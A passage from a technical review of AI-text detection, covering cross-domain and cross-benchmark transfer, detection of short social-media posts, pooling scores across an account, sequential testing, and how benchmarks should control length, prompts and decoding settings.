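A RoBERTa detector trained on all ten sources had an AUROC of 0.982 on MAGE's standard test set and caught 80.1% of AI texts at a 1% false-positive rate. From this baseline, the average AUROC fell by only 0.05, but the share of AI texts caught fell by 21 percentage points.

The detector did worst on BBC news, even though its training data still included short technology news, and best on a Reddit debating forum. This is the reverse of the usual gap between articles and posts. The sources also differ in length, so the table does not show the effect of register alone. Each true-positive rate depends on the few highest-scoring texts among 500 human ones, and Shen and colleagues ran the experiment only once, so small differences between rows mean little.

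The detector gave nearly every text an extreme score. On a scale from 0 (human) to 1 (AI), 99.4% of the 10,000 held-out texts scored at most 0.05 or at least 0.95, but only 69% of these near-certain verdicts were right. Nearly all the errors were false positives. Of the 5,000 human texts, 3,019 (60.4%) scored 0.95 or more, while only about 1% of the AI texts scored 0.05 or less. A score of 0.99 from this detector therefore does not mean a 99% chance that a machine wrote the text.

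Both failures occur here. A threshold of 0.5, or even 0.95, is far too low for unfamiliar text, and resetting it on human texts from the new source would bring the false-positive rate down to 1%. But the true-positive rates in the table already reflect such a reset, so their fall from 80% to 59% shows that the detector is worse at ranking AI text above human text, which recalibration cannot fix.

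### Transfer between benchmarks

In a harder test, Shen and colleagues trained detectors on one benchmark and tested them on another, which changes the AI models as well as the kind of text. They used MAGE, peer reviews from machine-learning conferences, FAID (student theses and paper abstracts) and MIRAGE (five domains). Each cell gives the AUROC, with the true-positive rate at a 1% false-positive rate in brackets.

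| Trained on | Peer reviews | MAGE | FAID | MIRAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer reviews | 1.000 (99.9%) | 0.533 (3.4%) | 0.785 (34.0%) | 0.752 (26.2%) |
| MAGE | 0.931 (52.9%) | 0.982 (80.1%) | 0.718 (3.8%) | 0.787 (24.2%) |
| FAID | 0.949 (83.2%) | 0.551 (3.5%) | 0.997 (92.4%) | 0.828 (37.5%) |
| MIRAGE | 0.995 (89.1%) | 0.605 (11.9%) | 0.920 (4.2%) | 0.976 (78.4%) |

The diagonal, from top left to bottom right, shows how detectors perform on the kind of text they were trained on. Each column uses the same test texts, so comparing its cells shows which training set works best for those texts. Comparing the cells in a row shows how well one training set works across different kinds of text, although some test sets are easier than others. Comparing a cell with its mirror image across the diagonal shows whether the result changes when the training and test types are swapped.

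The peer-review detector separates human and AI text perfectly on peer reviews but is close to guessing on MAGE at any threshold. The MIRAGE detector has a much higher AUROC on FAID, 0.920, but it catches only 4% of the AI texts at a 1% false-positive rate, because a small group of human texts scores higher than nearly all of them. Transfer also depends on direction, since the MIRAGE detector reaches an AUROC of 0.995 on peer reviews, while the peer-review detector reaches 0.752 on MIRAGE. The amount of data cannot explain this difference, because the MIRAGE training set has only 1,000 texts, but the larger RoBERTa model used for the MIRAGE detector might.

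A detector sometimes does better on a different benchmark than on a domain missing from its training data. On the five English domains of HC3, a collection of human and ChatGPT answers, the MAGE detector had an average AUROC of 0.988 and caught 90% of the AI texts at a 1% false-positive rate, far better than the average for MAGE sources left out of training. HC3 contains text from only one AI model, an early ChatGPT, which may be unusually easy to recognise.

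### Direction in two Chinese benchmarks

Two Chinese benchmarks from 2026 vary the domain while keeping the AI models fixed. In *C-ReD*, Qing, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained RoBERTa on human texts and AI versions of them, one domain at a time. This table gives the AUROCs for the smaller RoBERTa model on text by GPT-4o.

| Trained on | Exam essays | Film reviews | News | Academic | Q&A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
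| Exam essays | 0.977 | 0.849 | 0.864 | 0.806 | 0.892 |
| Film reviews | 0.769 | 1.000 | 0.583 | 0.668 | 0.921 |
| News | 0.905 | 0.984 | 0.989 | 0.933 | 0.948 |
| Academic | 0.857 | 0.883 | 0.906 | 0.963 | 0.800 |
| Q&A | 0.892 | 0.996 | 0.926 | 0.903 | 0.997 |

A detector trained on film reviews scores 0.583 on news, barely better than guessing, while one trained on news scores 0.984 on film reviews. Qing and colleagues repeated the experiment with a larger RoBERTa and with text by Qwen2.5, an Alibaba model. In all four combinations of detector and AI model, training on news and testing on reviews worked better than the reverse, by between 0.08 and 0.40. Excluding tests on the same kind of text as the training data, the averages in the table are 0.94 for detectors trained on news, 0.93 for those trained on question-and-answer text and 0.74 for those trained on film reviews. With Qwen2.5's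 text and the same small RoBERTa, however, the average for news drops to 0.74, below that for film reviews. The best source of training data therefore also depends on which AI model wrote the text.

In these cases the detector ranks texts less accurately, though some of the loss may come from length. The film reviews are 100 to 200 words long, while the news articles run up to 800 words and the answers range from 100 to 850. The answers include both short and long texts, which may be one reason a detector trained on them transfers well.

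Yang, Luo and colleagues (2026) largely removed this problem in *C-HAT-Bench* by choosing human texts of about 1,250 characters in all five domains. Six recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, produced the AI texts. Much of this material is collaborative, with models filling gaps in human texts, rewriting them or writing from detailed outlines. The main detector was a Chinese version of RoBERTa.

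The detector transferred best when trained on news, averaging 87.5% accuracy on the other four domains, with a range of 86.1% to 88.6%. It did worst on literature, averaging 78.2% when trained on other domains, but when trained on literature it averaged 85.4% on the others. A second detector with a different design also transferred best from news and did worst on literature.

Yang and colleagues used the labelled test texts to choose the best threshold for every pair of domains. The remaining errors therefore occur because the detector scores some human-written texts as more likely to be AI-generated than some AI-generated ones, not because the threshold is misplaced. Accuracy would be lower in practice, where there are no labels for the texts being judged and so no way to choose the best threshold for them.

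How well a detector works on another kind of text depends partly on what that text is, as the results for question-and-answer training data show. Question-and-answer text was among the best training domains in C-ReD, but in C-HAT-Bench training on it gave an average accuracy of only 79.9%. The source of the human writing does not explain the difference, because both benchmarks took their answers from Zhihu, a Chinese question site, and their news from the same archive. Most of the difference comes from the 61.8% accuracy on legal documents, a domain that C-ReD lacks. Average accuracy on the other three domains was about 86%, close to the result for news.

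### From news to posts

Transfer works better in one direction than the other because a narrow training set lets a detector succeed with fewer cues. If one habit of AI film reviews separates them perfectly from human ones, fine-tuning need not strengthen any other cue, so the detector can score perfectly on film reviews and near chance on news. A more varied training set contains exceptions to any single cue, so the detector has to use several. Yang and colleagues offer a similar explanation for why news and literature work well as training domains, but neither benchmark tests it by varying only the diversity of the training data.

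Film reviews are the closest thing to social-media posts in these experiments, because they are short and full of opinion. The C-ReD results suggest that a detector trained on news may keep much of its ranking on posts, and that one trained on posts would transfer less well to news. This evidence is weak because even the shortest film review is several times as long as a typical post, and because Xia and colleagues' detectors trained on Amazon reviews did comparatively well on news.

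C-ReD also does not show whether a threshold set on news would work on reviews, so anyone using a news detector on posts would still need to recalibrate it on posts known to be written by people.

### One threshold for every test

In *Feature-Augmented Transformers for Robust AI-Text Detection Across Domains and Generators* (2026), researchers trained detectors on HC3 PLUS, which extends HC3 with translations, summaries and paraphrases. They set each detector's threshold on held-out HC3 PLUS texts and did not reset it for any later test. On ordinary answers from HC3 PLUS, balanced accuracy (the average of the shares of human and AI texts classified correctly) was 98.3% for BERT and 99.5% for RoBERTa. The table shows the detectors' errors on M4, the multi-domain collection used earlier to compare Wikipedia with arXiv.

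| M4 domain | Human flagged, BERT | AI missed, BERT | Human flagged, RoBERTa | AI missed, RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 9.9% | 15.3% | 51.6% | 10.7% |
| wikiHow | 6.6% | 31.9% | 49.2% | 20.7% |
| Reddit | 0.9% | 27.6% | 46.1% | 6.2% |
| arXiv | 41.5% | 19.8% | 0.0% | 15.4% |
| Peer reviews | 0.0% | 50.2% | 0.7% | 20.7% |

The two detectors were trained on the same texts but made opposite errors. RoBERTa flagged nearly half of the human Reddit texts and none of the arXiv ones, while BERT flagged 1% of the Reddit texts and 42% of the arXiv ones. RoBERTa's false alarms on Reddit are especially odd because most of the questions in the original HC3 come from Reddit. A detector's training domains are evidently not enough to predict even which kind of text it will misclassify more often.

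The error rates allow a rough estimate of how much a new threshold would help. RoBERTa caught 93.8% of AI Reddit texts. If scores are normally distributed with equal spread, the average AI score is 1.54 standard deviations above the threshold and the average human score is 0.10 below it. A threshold halfway between them would raise balanced accuracy from 74% to about 79%, so the threshold accounts for only part of the problem. BERT's balanced accuracy on arXiv is 69%, and its best threshold would give about 70%, so the problem there is almost entirely that its scores don't separate AI texts from human ones well. On peer reviews, BERT flagged no human texts and missed half the AI ones, so a lower threshold would probably help considerably.

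The best detector in the study combined DeBERTaV3 with measured features of the text. On M4, its AUROC was 0.944, compared with 1.000 on ordinary HC3 PLUS answers, and it wrongly flagged 18.6% of human texts. Under the same assumption, a threshold that limited false positives to 1% would catch slightly less than half of the AI texts in M4. On the AI-Text-Detection-Pile, a much larger outside collection, the AUROC fell to 0.815 and the detector flagged 44% of human texts, so changing the threshold would not be enough to correct its performance there.

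*Specificity Bias and the Wikipedia Paradox* reports that false positives were common on Wikipedia introductions and almost absent on local news. This difference looks more like a threshold problem. Setting a separate threshold for each kind of text would correct the false-positive rates, but the error rates alone do not show how much AI text the detector would then catch.

### Do linguistic differences predict transfer?

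Xia and colleagues looked for features of language that would explain why some transfers fail. For each of 80 features, such as the frequency of passives or pronouns, they took the difference between human and AI text in the training domain and subtracted the same difference in the test domain:

$$\Delta_f = (f_{\text{human}} - f_{\text{AI}})_{\text{train}} - (f_{\text{human}} - f_{\text{AI}})_{\text{test}}$$

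They then correlated this shift with accuracy over all pairs of domains. Passive voice had the strongest correlation for both of their detectors, at about 0.3, which accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in accuracy. They suggest that abstracts make a poor training domain because abstracts contain so many passives. But among 80 features, a few will correlate with accuracy by chance. After Xia and colleagues corrected for this, no feature remained significant for transfer between domains, though dozens did for transfer between AI models.

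The formula may hide some effects because the shift changes sign with the direction of transfer. If the human–AI difference in passives is 3 for abstracts and 1 for news, the shift is 2 from abstracts to news and −2 from news to abstracts. The measure can therefore detect only features that make transfer better in one direction than the other, and a feature that harmed both directions equally would show no correlation, however much harm it did. The null result leaves open whether detectors transfer better between domains with more similar human–AI differences, which the absolute size of the shift would test.

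### Adding domains and adding features

Training on more domains works well if they include the one where the detector will be used. Qing and colleagues also trained the small RoBERTa on text from all five C-ReD domains and seven AI models together. On GPT-4o's text, its AUROC in each domain was within about 0.02 of that of a detector trained on that domain alone.

Training on other domains is a much weaker substitute. Shen and colleagues trained detectors on several benchmarks and tested them on the one left out. The table compares their best detector trained this way with those trained on a single benchmark.

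| Test benchmark | Average single benchmark | Best single benchmark | Pooled | Trained on the test benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer reviews | 0.958 | 0.995 | 0.997 | 1.000 |
| MAGE | 0.563 | 0.605 | 0.610 | 0.982 |
| FAID | 0.808 | 0.920 | 0.828 | 0.997 |
| MIRAGE | 0.789 | 0.828 | 0.868 | 0.976 |

Training on pooled benchmarks always beat the average result of training on a single one, which is useful to a developer who cannot know in advance which benchmark will transfer best. But on three of the four benchmarks, pooling closed less than half of the gap, and on FAID it did worse than training on MIRAGE alone, so Shen and colleagues are right that adding data from other sources does not solve the problem.

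Labelled texts from the new domain help far more. FAID trained a RoBERTa detector on its academic texts to sort writing into human, AI and mixed. The detector got 72.7% right on essays from an English-language exam, and 91.5% after further training on a separate set of such essays, close to the 93.7% it scored on academic text.

The gains are smaller with very few labelled texts. Shen and colleagues trained a detector to adapt quickly, gave it ten human and ten AI texts from the left-out MAGE source, and combined its scores with those of the original detector. The average share of AI texts caught at a 1% false-positive rate rose from 59% to 69%. They write that the combination improved results on all ten sources, but the share caught fell from 66% to 64% on the Reddit explanations.

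Adding linguistic features has a modest effect at best. In *Feature-Augmented Transformers for Robust AI-Text Detection Across Domains and Generators*, adding 30 features, including readability, vocabulary variety and punctuation, raised BERT's average balanced accuracy on M4 from 79.6% to 81.9%. The largest gain was on arXiv, from 69.4% to 75.6%. The threshold was fixed and the comparison does not include AUROCs, so some of the improvement may come from a threshold that happened to suit M4 better.

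The tests of individual features are less convincing. Removing the readability features from the DeBERTaV3 detector lowered its balanced accuracy by 1.65 percentage points, the largest drop for any group. But the full detector's accuracy had a standard deviation of 1.04 points across five training runs that differed only in their random starting point. A version that added only the readability features scored 83.15%, the same as the five-run average of the version with all 30 features. The other features may therefore add nothing on unfamiliar text.

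## Can posts be judged better by training on posts or pooling an account's posts?

Training a detector on posts makes it far more accurate on similar posts, but much of the gain disappears on posts from other sources. Pooling, which combines the scores of many posts from one account, has worked better on real bots, but it judges the account rather than each post. A developer can use both by training a detector to get more evidence from each post and then pooling its scores across the account.

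### Training on Reddit and Telegram messages

Trokhymovych and colleagues collected 73,521 human messages in 17 languages and paired them with AI imitations. They fine-tuned the multilingual models mBERT, XLM-RoBERTa and Gemma 3 on this data and tested them on messages by users absent from the training set. XLM-RoBERTa did best, with an AUROC of 0.969. Binoculars, running on Qwen models to cover more languages, reached 0.665.

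The table shows how AUROC changes with message length. Two of the detectors were trained on other social-media data, OSM-Det on AIGTBench and a second XLM-RoBERTa on MultiSocial.

| Detector | All messages | Up to 50 characters | 50 to 150 | Over 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XLM-RoBERTa, trained on this data | 0.969 | 0.920 | 0.976 | 0.990 |
| XLM-RoBERTa, trained on MultiSocial | 0.700 | 0.632 | 0.686 | 0.786 |
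| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.681 | 0.620 | 0.673 | 0.781 |
| Binoculars | 0.665 | 0.615 | 0.671 | 0.780 |
| OSM-Det | 0.603 | 0.577 | 0.643 | 0.591 |

The detector trained on this data ranks messages of fifty characters, or about ten words, better than Binoculars ranks messages over three times as long. The right training can therefore make up for a lot of missing text, but it doesn't remove the effect of length.

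Trokhymovych and colleagues do not report true-positive rates. If scores for human and AI messages are normally distributed with equal spread, an AUROC of 0.969 corresponds to catching about 62% of AI messages at a 1% false-positive rate, and 0.920 to about 37%. A platform that must keep false alarms rare would still miss most of the shortest AI messages.

The platform made little difference. XLM-RoBERTa scored 0.980 on Reddit and 0.954 on Telegram, and Trokhymovych and colleagues suggest that the gap is partly because Reddit messages are longer. But Binoculars did slightly better on Telegram (0.679 against 0.655), as did Fast-DetectGPT and OSM-Det, so length can't be the only difference between the platforms. Language made a larger difference for Chinese, on which XLM-RoBERTa scored 0.733, compared with at least 0.93 on each of the other 16 languages.

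Two models wrote the AI messages, and the larger model's were harder to detect. XLM-RoBERTa's AUROC was 0.978 on the smaller model's messages and 0.961 on the larger model's, while Binoculars' AUROC fell from 0.727 to 0.607.

### Posts by real bots

A detector may do well on AI posts that researchers generate but badly on those that bot operators publish. To check this, Trokhymovych and colleagues used Fox8-23, a collection of Twitter accounts that Yang and Menczer (2023) describe in *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*. Its 1,140 bots promoted three suspicious websites, and some were identifiable because they posted a chatbot's refusals. The other 1,140 accounts belong to people, whose tweets date from years before ChatGPT.

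On single Fox8-23 posts, the three models trained on the Reddit and Telegram data had AUROCs of 0.71 to 0.72. By the same normal approximation, they would catch only about 7% of AI posts at a 1% false-positive rate. Detectors trained on other social-media datasets did worse. OSM-Det scored 0.999 on AIGTBench but 0.620 on Fox8-23, and the MultiSocial detector fell from 0.974 on its own data to 0.582.

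Some of the drop may come from incorrect labels. Yang and Menczer can't guarantee that a language model wrote everything the bots posted. If humans wrote a third of the bots' posts, a detector with an AUROC of 0.83 on the rest would score 0.72 overall.

Fox8-23 may also be too easy for two other reasons. The bots talk mostly about cryptocurrency and the human accounts don't, so a detector that gives higher scores to promotional posts would appear to detect AI text. All 1,140 bots also seem to belong to one operation, so they are closer to a single example of an AI-powered botnet than to 1,140 independent examples.

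Earlier detectors also did worse on unfamiliar posts. Stiff and Johansson (2021), in *Detecting computer-generated disinformation*, fine-tuned OpenAI's large RoBERTa detector on several kinds of text, including tweets. Fine-tuning raised its accuracy from 67% to 82% on tweets from the same collection, but lowered it from 78% to 68% on TweepFake, whose tweets came from other generators.

### Cues from the way a dataset was made

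A detector trained on posts can also score highly for the wrong reason. In *CrisisFake*, Zhou and Zhan (2026) tested detectors on disaster posts that averaged 13 to 17 words. Each of the 3,000 human posts came with a lightly proofread copy, an AI post stating the same facts, and a more emotional version of that AI post.

Training on posts seemed to help OSM-Det. At first, the detector did little better than guessing on these posts, with an AUROC of 0.521. Zhou and Zhan kept its network fixed and trained a new final layer on posts about other disasters, which raised the AUROC to 0.817. With a threshold set in advance, the retrained detector caught 28% of AI posts and flagged 1.7% of human ones.

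But Zhou and Zhan also built a classifier that ignored the wording and used only seven surface features: the word count, the character count, and whether the post contained a hashtag, a link, a user mention, a long dash or a stray "RT" (the old mark of a retweet). It scored 0.784 at separating original human posts from factual AI posts, while the retrained OSM-Det scored only 0.733. The stray "RT" appeared in 11% of the AI posts and almost none of the human ones because a cleaning step had removed the user name that followed it.

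When Zhou and Zhan removed these cues and retrained OSM-Det, its AUROC on the same comparison fell from 0.733 to 0.594, which erased about 60% of the detector's advantage over guessing.

The Reddit and Telegram data could contain similar cues, since the human messages have many more links than the imitations. Trokhymovych and colleagues didn't run this kind of check. But their detectors beat the others on Fox8-23, which they weren't trained on, so they probably also learned something more general.

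The choice of AI model also limits detection. In the Canadian study *When Detection Fails* (Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko, 2025), posts from privately fine-tuned models were much harder to detect.

### Training methods for short text

Some training methods target short text of any kind. *Multiscale Positive-Unlabeled Detection of AI-Generated Texts* (Tian, Chen and colleagues, 2023) starts from the observation that some short texts can't be identified as human or AI. A person and a chatbot asked when the United States celebrates its independence may give nearly the same one-sentence answer, so labelling one "human" and the other "AI" teaches a detector nothing useful.

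The method randomly deletes sentences from the training texts, so that the detector is trained on short examples as well as long ones. It also changes the penalty for errors in training to treat short AI texts as partly unlabelled. The shorter the text, the less its AI label counts.

They trained RoBERTa on full human and ChatGPT answers from HC3 and tested it on full answers and single sentences. The table gives F1 scores.

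| Training method | Full answers | Single sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 97.4 | 58.6 |
| New penalty only | 97.5 | 45.3 |
| Sentence deletion only | 96.4 | 82.8 |
| Both | 98.4 | 85.3 |

Deleting sentences from the training texts accounts for about nine-tenths of the improvement on single sentences. The new penalty adds a little when combined with deletion, but doesn't improve detection of short text by itself. The original detector therefore did poorly on short text mostly because it had been trained on too little of it, which is easy to fix.

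The gain was much smaller on TweepFake, where accuracy rose from 89.6% to 91.4%. Its tweets average 25 tokens, the same as the HC3 sentences, but training on them already exposes a detector to short text. Tian and colleagues used only the new penalty on this dataset, without sentence deletion.

A similar result comes from ArguGPT, an essay benchmark that Fraser and colleagues discuss in their survey. A detector trained on whole essays classified 50% of single sentences correctly, and 93% after its developers added sentences to the training data. Training on shorter text doesn't seem to reduce accuracy much on longer text. In *DetectRL* (2024), trained detectors did about equally well on passages of 160 to 180 words whatever the length of their training texts.

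### Why averaging an account's scores helps

A 25-token tweet contains limited evidence, however well a detector is trained, but an account usually has many tweets. If one source wrote them all, averaging their scores combines the evidence from each, just as scoring a longer text would.

Trokhymovych and colleagues averaged each detector's scores over all of an account's posts in Fox8-23. The detector GECScore measures how little a text changes when a language model corrects its grammar.

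| Detector | AUROC, single posts | AUROC, accounts |
|---|---|---|
| mBERT | 0.720 | 0.989 |
| XLM-RoBERTa | 0.714 | 0.972 |
| Gemma 3 | 0.722 | 0.941 |
| OSM-Det | 0.620 | 0.861 |
| GECScore | 0.593 | 0.811 |
| XLM-RoBERTa trained on MultiSocial | 0.582 | 0.744 |
| Binoculars | 0.550 | 0.688 |

Every detector improved, and mBERT already reached about 0.97 with 20 randomly chosen posts per account. The 0.989 slightly overstates the performance a developer could expect, because nobody could have known beforehand that mBERT would score highest. A developer who chose the model that did best on the Reddit and Telegram messages would have picked XLM-RoBERTa and got 0.972.

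The three models at the top are almost equal on single posts but not on accounts. One possible explanation is lasting differences between writers, which extra text doesn't average out. Let $s$ again be the standard deviation of personal averages, now among AI accounts as well as human ones, $\sigma$ the standard deviation of an account's posts around its own average, and $d$ the gap between the average AI post and the average human post. If everything is normally distributed, averaging $N$ posts gives

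$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2\,(s^2 + \sigma^2/N)}}\right)$$

The next table starts from a single-post AUROC of 0.72. The second column assumes no lasting differences between accounts, and the last two assume that such differences make up 5.5% of the variance in single-post scores, a value chosen to fit mBERT's results.

| Posts averaged | AUROC, no lasting differences | AUROC, with them | AI accounts caught at 1% FPR, with them |
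|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 7% |
| 5 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 26% |
| 10 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 42% |
| 20 | 0.995 | 0.97 | 60% |
| 100 | 1.000 | 0.99 | 82% |

For Gemma 3, lasting differences would have to make up about 13% of the variance. A detector's accuracy on single posts therefore poorly predicts how much it will gain from pooling.

Pooling also can't correct a detector that ranks human and AI posts in the wrong order more often than not. In Zhou and Zhan's test, Binoculars had an AUROC of 0.417 with a pair of Qwen models, and averaging 20 independent posts would lower that to about 0.17.

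### Joining posts instead of averaging scores

Another way to pool posts is to join them into one long text and score that. Stiff and Johansson did this with tweets in the GPT-2 era, and their detector's accuracy rose from 82.2% on single tweets to 98.9% on ten joined tweets.

Yang and Menczer got poor results when they joined each Fox8 bot's tweets and ran them through OpenAI's 2023 classifier, which scored most of the combined texts near zero, meaning human. They suspect the classifier was misled because the tweets were not written in one session. A string of unrelated tweets is unlike anything in most detectors' training data, so averaging the scores of individual posts is probably safer unless the developer has tested the detector on joined posts.

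### What pooling assumes

Pooling assumes that one source wrote all the posts, a restriction that Stiff and Johansson also state for joined tweets. Accounts that a bot and a person run together, which Fraser and colleagues call "cyborgs", break this assumption. In the example above, the average for an account that uses AI for half its posts is only half as far from the human average. The AUROC for detecting such accounts would be at most 0.89 even with unlimited posts. For accounts that use AI for a fifth of their posts, it would be at most 0.69.

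The posts also need to be different from each other. Near-copies, which are common among spam accounts, add almost no evidence.

The third assumption, that people have no lasting writing habits that a detector mistakes for AI, is never quite true. If someone's predictable English puts their average score above the threshold, each extra post makes a false alarm more likely.

Yang and Menczer pooled each account's tweets by averaging their OpenAI classifier scores. The account averages had a mean of 57.7 and a standard deviation of 2.6 for bots, and a mean of 48.6 and a standard deviation of 9.7 for humans. The best threshold, 52.7, gave an F1 score of 0.84. If the averages in both groups are normally distributed, that threshold catches 97% of the bots but flags about a third of the humans.

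They then tried the threshold on 1,986 randomly sampled Twitter accounts, and it flagged 815 of them (41%). They checked the 250 highest-scoring accounts by hand, and only a few looked suspicious. Many of the false alarms were accounts with just one or two very short tweets, such as "thank you" or "amen", both of which scored over 60.

An account with two tweets needs a higher threshold than one with a hundred, for the same reason that a short text does. In the example above, a threshold that flags 1% of human accounts with 20 posts would flag 23% of those with a single post. A platform should therefore calibrate its threshold to the number of posts as well as their length, or give no verdict on accounts that have posted too little.

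### Watching an account over time

If a platform checks posts as they appear and flags an account as soon as one exceeds the threshold, the chance of wrongly flagging a human grows with each post. Chen and Wang (2024) explain this in *Online Detection of LLM-Generated Texts via Sequential Hypothesis Testing by Betting*. If a detector correctly clears a share $\delta$ of human posts, the chance that it flags a person at least once in $T$ independent posts is $1-\delta^T$. With a 1% false-positive rate per post, the chance is 18% after 20 posts and 63% after 100.

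Their alternative works like a series of bets. It starts with a wealth $W$ of 1, and for each new post $y_t$ it draws a text $x_t$ from a pool of known human writing. With $\phi$ for the detector's score, the wealth becomes

$$W_t = W_{t-1}\,\bigl(1 + \theta_t\,[\phi(y_t) - \phi(x_t)]\bigr)$$

where $\theta_t$ is the size of the bet, which the method adjusts as it learns which way the scores differ. Suppose $\theta$ is 0.5 and the post scores 0.7 while the human text scores 0.3. The wealth grows to 1.2. If the next post scores 0.1 *below* its human text, the wealth drops to 1.14.

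The method flags the account once the wealth reaches $1/\alpha$, which is 20 for a 5% false-positive rate. If the account's posts have the same average score as the human pool, no bet has a positive expected gain, and the chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 5%. The platform can therefore check after every post without raising the false-positive rate above 5%.

The guarantee covers only people whose average score equals the pool's, and few people's will match exactly. Given enough posts, the test will eventually flag anyone whose scores differ consistently from the pool's. That includes people whose writing scores as unusually human, because the test checks for differences in both directions. Comparing an account's newer posts with its own posts from before ChatGPT, where it has any, might avoid some of this, but Chen and Wang's test doesn't do that.

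*PILOT* (2025), an experimental tool for customising social-media feeds, already uses a simpler form of pooling. Its Binoculars detector needs at least 64 tokens, so the tool gathers up to about 900 characters of an author's recent posts and skips authors with fewer than 280. It shows the result on every post by that author, including any written without AI. Trokhymovych and colleagues warn against using their detectors for automatic bans and want a person to review any case before a platform punishes an account.

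## What should a benchmark control for?

To explain the gap between articles and posts, a benchmark has to vary length and register separately and keep everything else the same, including the AI models, prompts and settings. It also needs enough human-written texts of each kind to measure a low false-positive rate. None of the benchmarks below does all of this, though several do parts of it well.

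### Length as a shortcut

If the AI texts in a dataset are longer than the human ones, a detector can score well from length alone. Suppose AI answers average 200 words and human answers 120, with a standard deviation of 60 words in both groups. A program that only counts words then has an AUROC of 0.83. The same program would do no better than chance on posts where both groups average 30 words, and anyone could evade it by asking a chatbot for a shorter answer.

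Held-out texts from the same dataset don't reveal the problem, because they have the same difference in length as the training texts. *When Benchmarks Mislead* (2026), which found length shortcuts in datasets for detecting fake news and sarcasm, recommends also testing on a different dataset and repeating the test with length held constant. An easy extra check is to publish the word counter's AUROC beside the detectors' results. It would be close to 0.5 in a well-matched benchmark.

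Baidya and colleagues tried to remove length as a shortcut in HC3 and ELI5 by pairing each human answer with an AI answer whose word count was within 20% of its own. This kept 46,210 of the 46,726 HC3 texts and 28,578 of the 30,000 ELI5 texts. They call this step critical but report no results without it, so its effect on the scores is unknown.

Surprisingly few texts dropped out. If each AI answer could be matched only once, the human and AI answers in HC3 must have been similar in length before matching. If one AI answer could match several human ones, copies of it may have ended up in both the training set and the test set. A 20% tolerance also allows AI answers to be consistently longer or shorter than their human matches. In the example above, if every AI answer were 20% longer than its match, the word counter would still have an AUROC of 0.60.

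Baidya and colleagues capped Mistral's ELI5 answers at 150 tokens. Any answer that reached the cap stopped mid-sentence, which human answers rarely do, so the cap may have created a new shortcut for detectors.

### What trimming distorts

A benchmark can make text lengths exactly equal by trimming the longer text in each human–AI pair to the token count of the shorter one. Wang, Rushing and colleagues (2026) did this in *Local Entropy Fluctuations for Black-Box LLM-Generated Text Detection*, which tested zero-shot detectors on text by five recent models, including Gemma 4 31B and Mistral Small 4. For most of their datasets, they first selected human documents of at least 200 words, asked the models for about 150 words and stopped the output at 200 tokens.

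Trimming a pair to equal length cuts off the ending of only the longer text. The trimmed ELI5 pairs averaged 170 to 183 tokens, below the 200-token cap, so the AI answer was probably the shorter one in most pairs and would keep its closing sentence while the human answer broke off. This barely affects a zero-shot detector that averages over tokens, but a trained detector could learn to treat a missing full stop as a sign of a human author. In a social-media post, trimming may also remove a closing hashtag or joke.

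Excerpts also differ from complete texts. Ozaman warns that the human passages in the Kazakh benchmark are excerpts from published pages while the AI passages are complete compositions, so some of the difference between them comes from form rather than authorship. A classifier that used only 23 surface statistics, such as the spread of sentence lengths and the frequency of digits, reached an AUROC of 0.979 on these passages.

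A fairer procedure would cut both texts at the end of a sentence, a little before the shorter one finishes, so that both lose their endings. A benchmark could also include untrimmed texts that happen to be equally long. Comparing them with the trimmed ones would show how much trimming changes the results.

The unit of length matters too. Wang and colleagues measured length in tokens, using the tokenizer of the model that wrote the AI text, but most of their detectors used another model's tokenizer. Slang and unusual names take more tokens per word, so a human post and an AI post with the same number of tokens can have different numbers of words.

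### Crossing register with length

To separate length from register, a benchmark needs long informal texts and short formal ones as well as short posts and long articles. A possible design has six cells:

| | About 40 tokens | About 150 tokens | About 400 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal | news briefs | encyclopedia introductions | news articles |
| Informal | posts and replies | product reviews, longer comments | long Reddit posts, personal blogs |

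Each row shows the effect of length within one register, and each column shows the effect of register at one length. If accuracy falls faster along the informal row than along the formal one, length and register interact, so a single number can't describe the effect of either.

Quaremba and colleagues tested detectors on arXiv texts of 25 to 400 characters, which covers formal writing at a range of lengths. Repeating the test on social-media posts of the same lengths, with the same detectors and AI models, would provide the comparison with informal writing.

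One of Wang and colleagues' results shows why missing combinations of length and domain matter. Their detector measures how sharply the scoring model's uncertainty rises and falls from one token to the next. Its AUROC was between 0.88 and 0.97 on six datasets but only 0.56 on PubMedQA, a set of biomedical answers. They suggest that technical terms make human biomedical writing look like machine text. But the PubMedQA answers were only about 33 tokens long, compared with 170 to 200 for the other datasets. Without longer biomedical texts or equally short everyday ones, nobody can tell whether the technical terms or the short length explains the low score.

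### The same models, prompts and settings in every cell

The way a model generates text can affect detection accuracy far more than the domain does. For *RAID*, Dugan, Hwang and colleagues (2024) took about 2,000 human texts from each of eight domains (fewer for movie reviews) and had 11 AI models write counterparts with up to four decoding settings. A decoding setting determines how a model picks each token from its probabilities. Greedy decoding always takes the most likely token, while sampling draws one at random according to the probabilities. A repetition penalty lowers the probability of tokens the model has already used.

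A benchmark should control for the model that generated the text and its decoding settings. At a 5% false-positive rate, Binoculars detected all the news articles that GPT-4 wrote with greedy decoding, but only 0.1% of those that Mistral wrote with sampling and a repetition penalty. Averaged over all models and settings, it detected 80.7% of AI news articles and 79.4% of AI Reddit posts. If a benchmark took its news from GPT-4 and its posts from Mistral, the difference between the models would outweigh any effect of domain.

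A benchmark should also control for the prompt, which can have a large effect on detection. Wang and colleagues had OLMo 3.1 32B write from the same human openings with and without an explicit instruction. The average AUROC of Fast-DetectGPT was 0.715 without the instruction and 0.515 with it. One common prompting method gives the model the first 30 words of a human text to continue, which cannot work for posts that average 13 words. Prompting with a topic or a one-sentence summary works for both posts and articles, and it lets the benchmark match topics across the two, for example by using articles and posts about the same fare increase.

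The amount of human input should also match between the news articles and the social-media posts. Fraser and colleagues distinguish between text that a model writes from a general request and text that it only paraphrases or polishes. If a benchmark's AI posts are paraphrases of human posts and its AI articles start from a headline, the posts may be harder to detect simply because they contain more human wording.

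### Choosing and splitting the human texts

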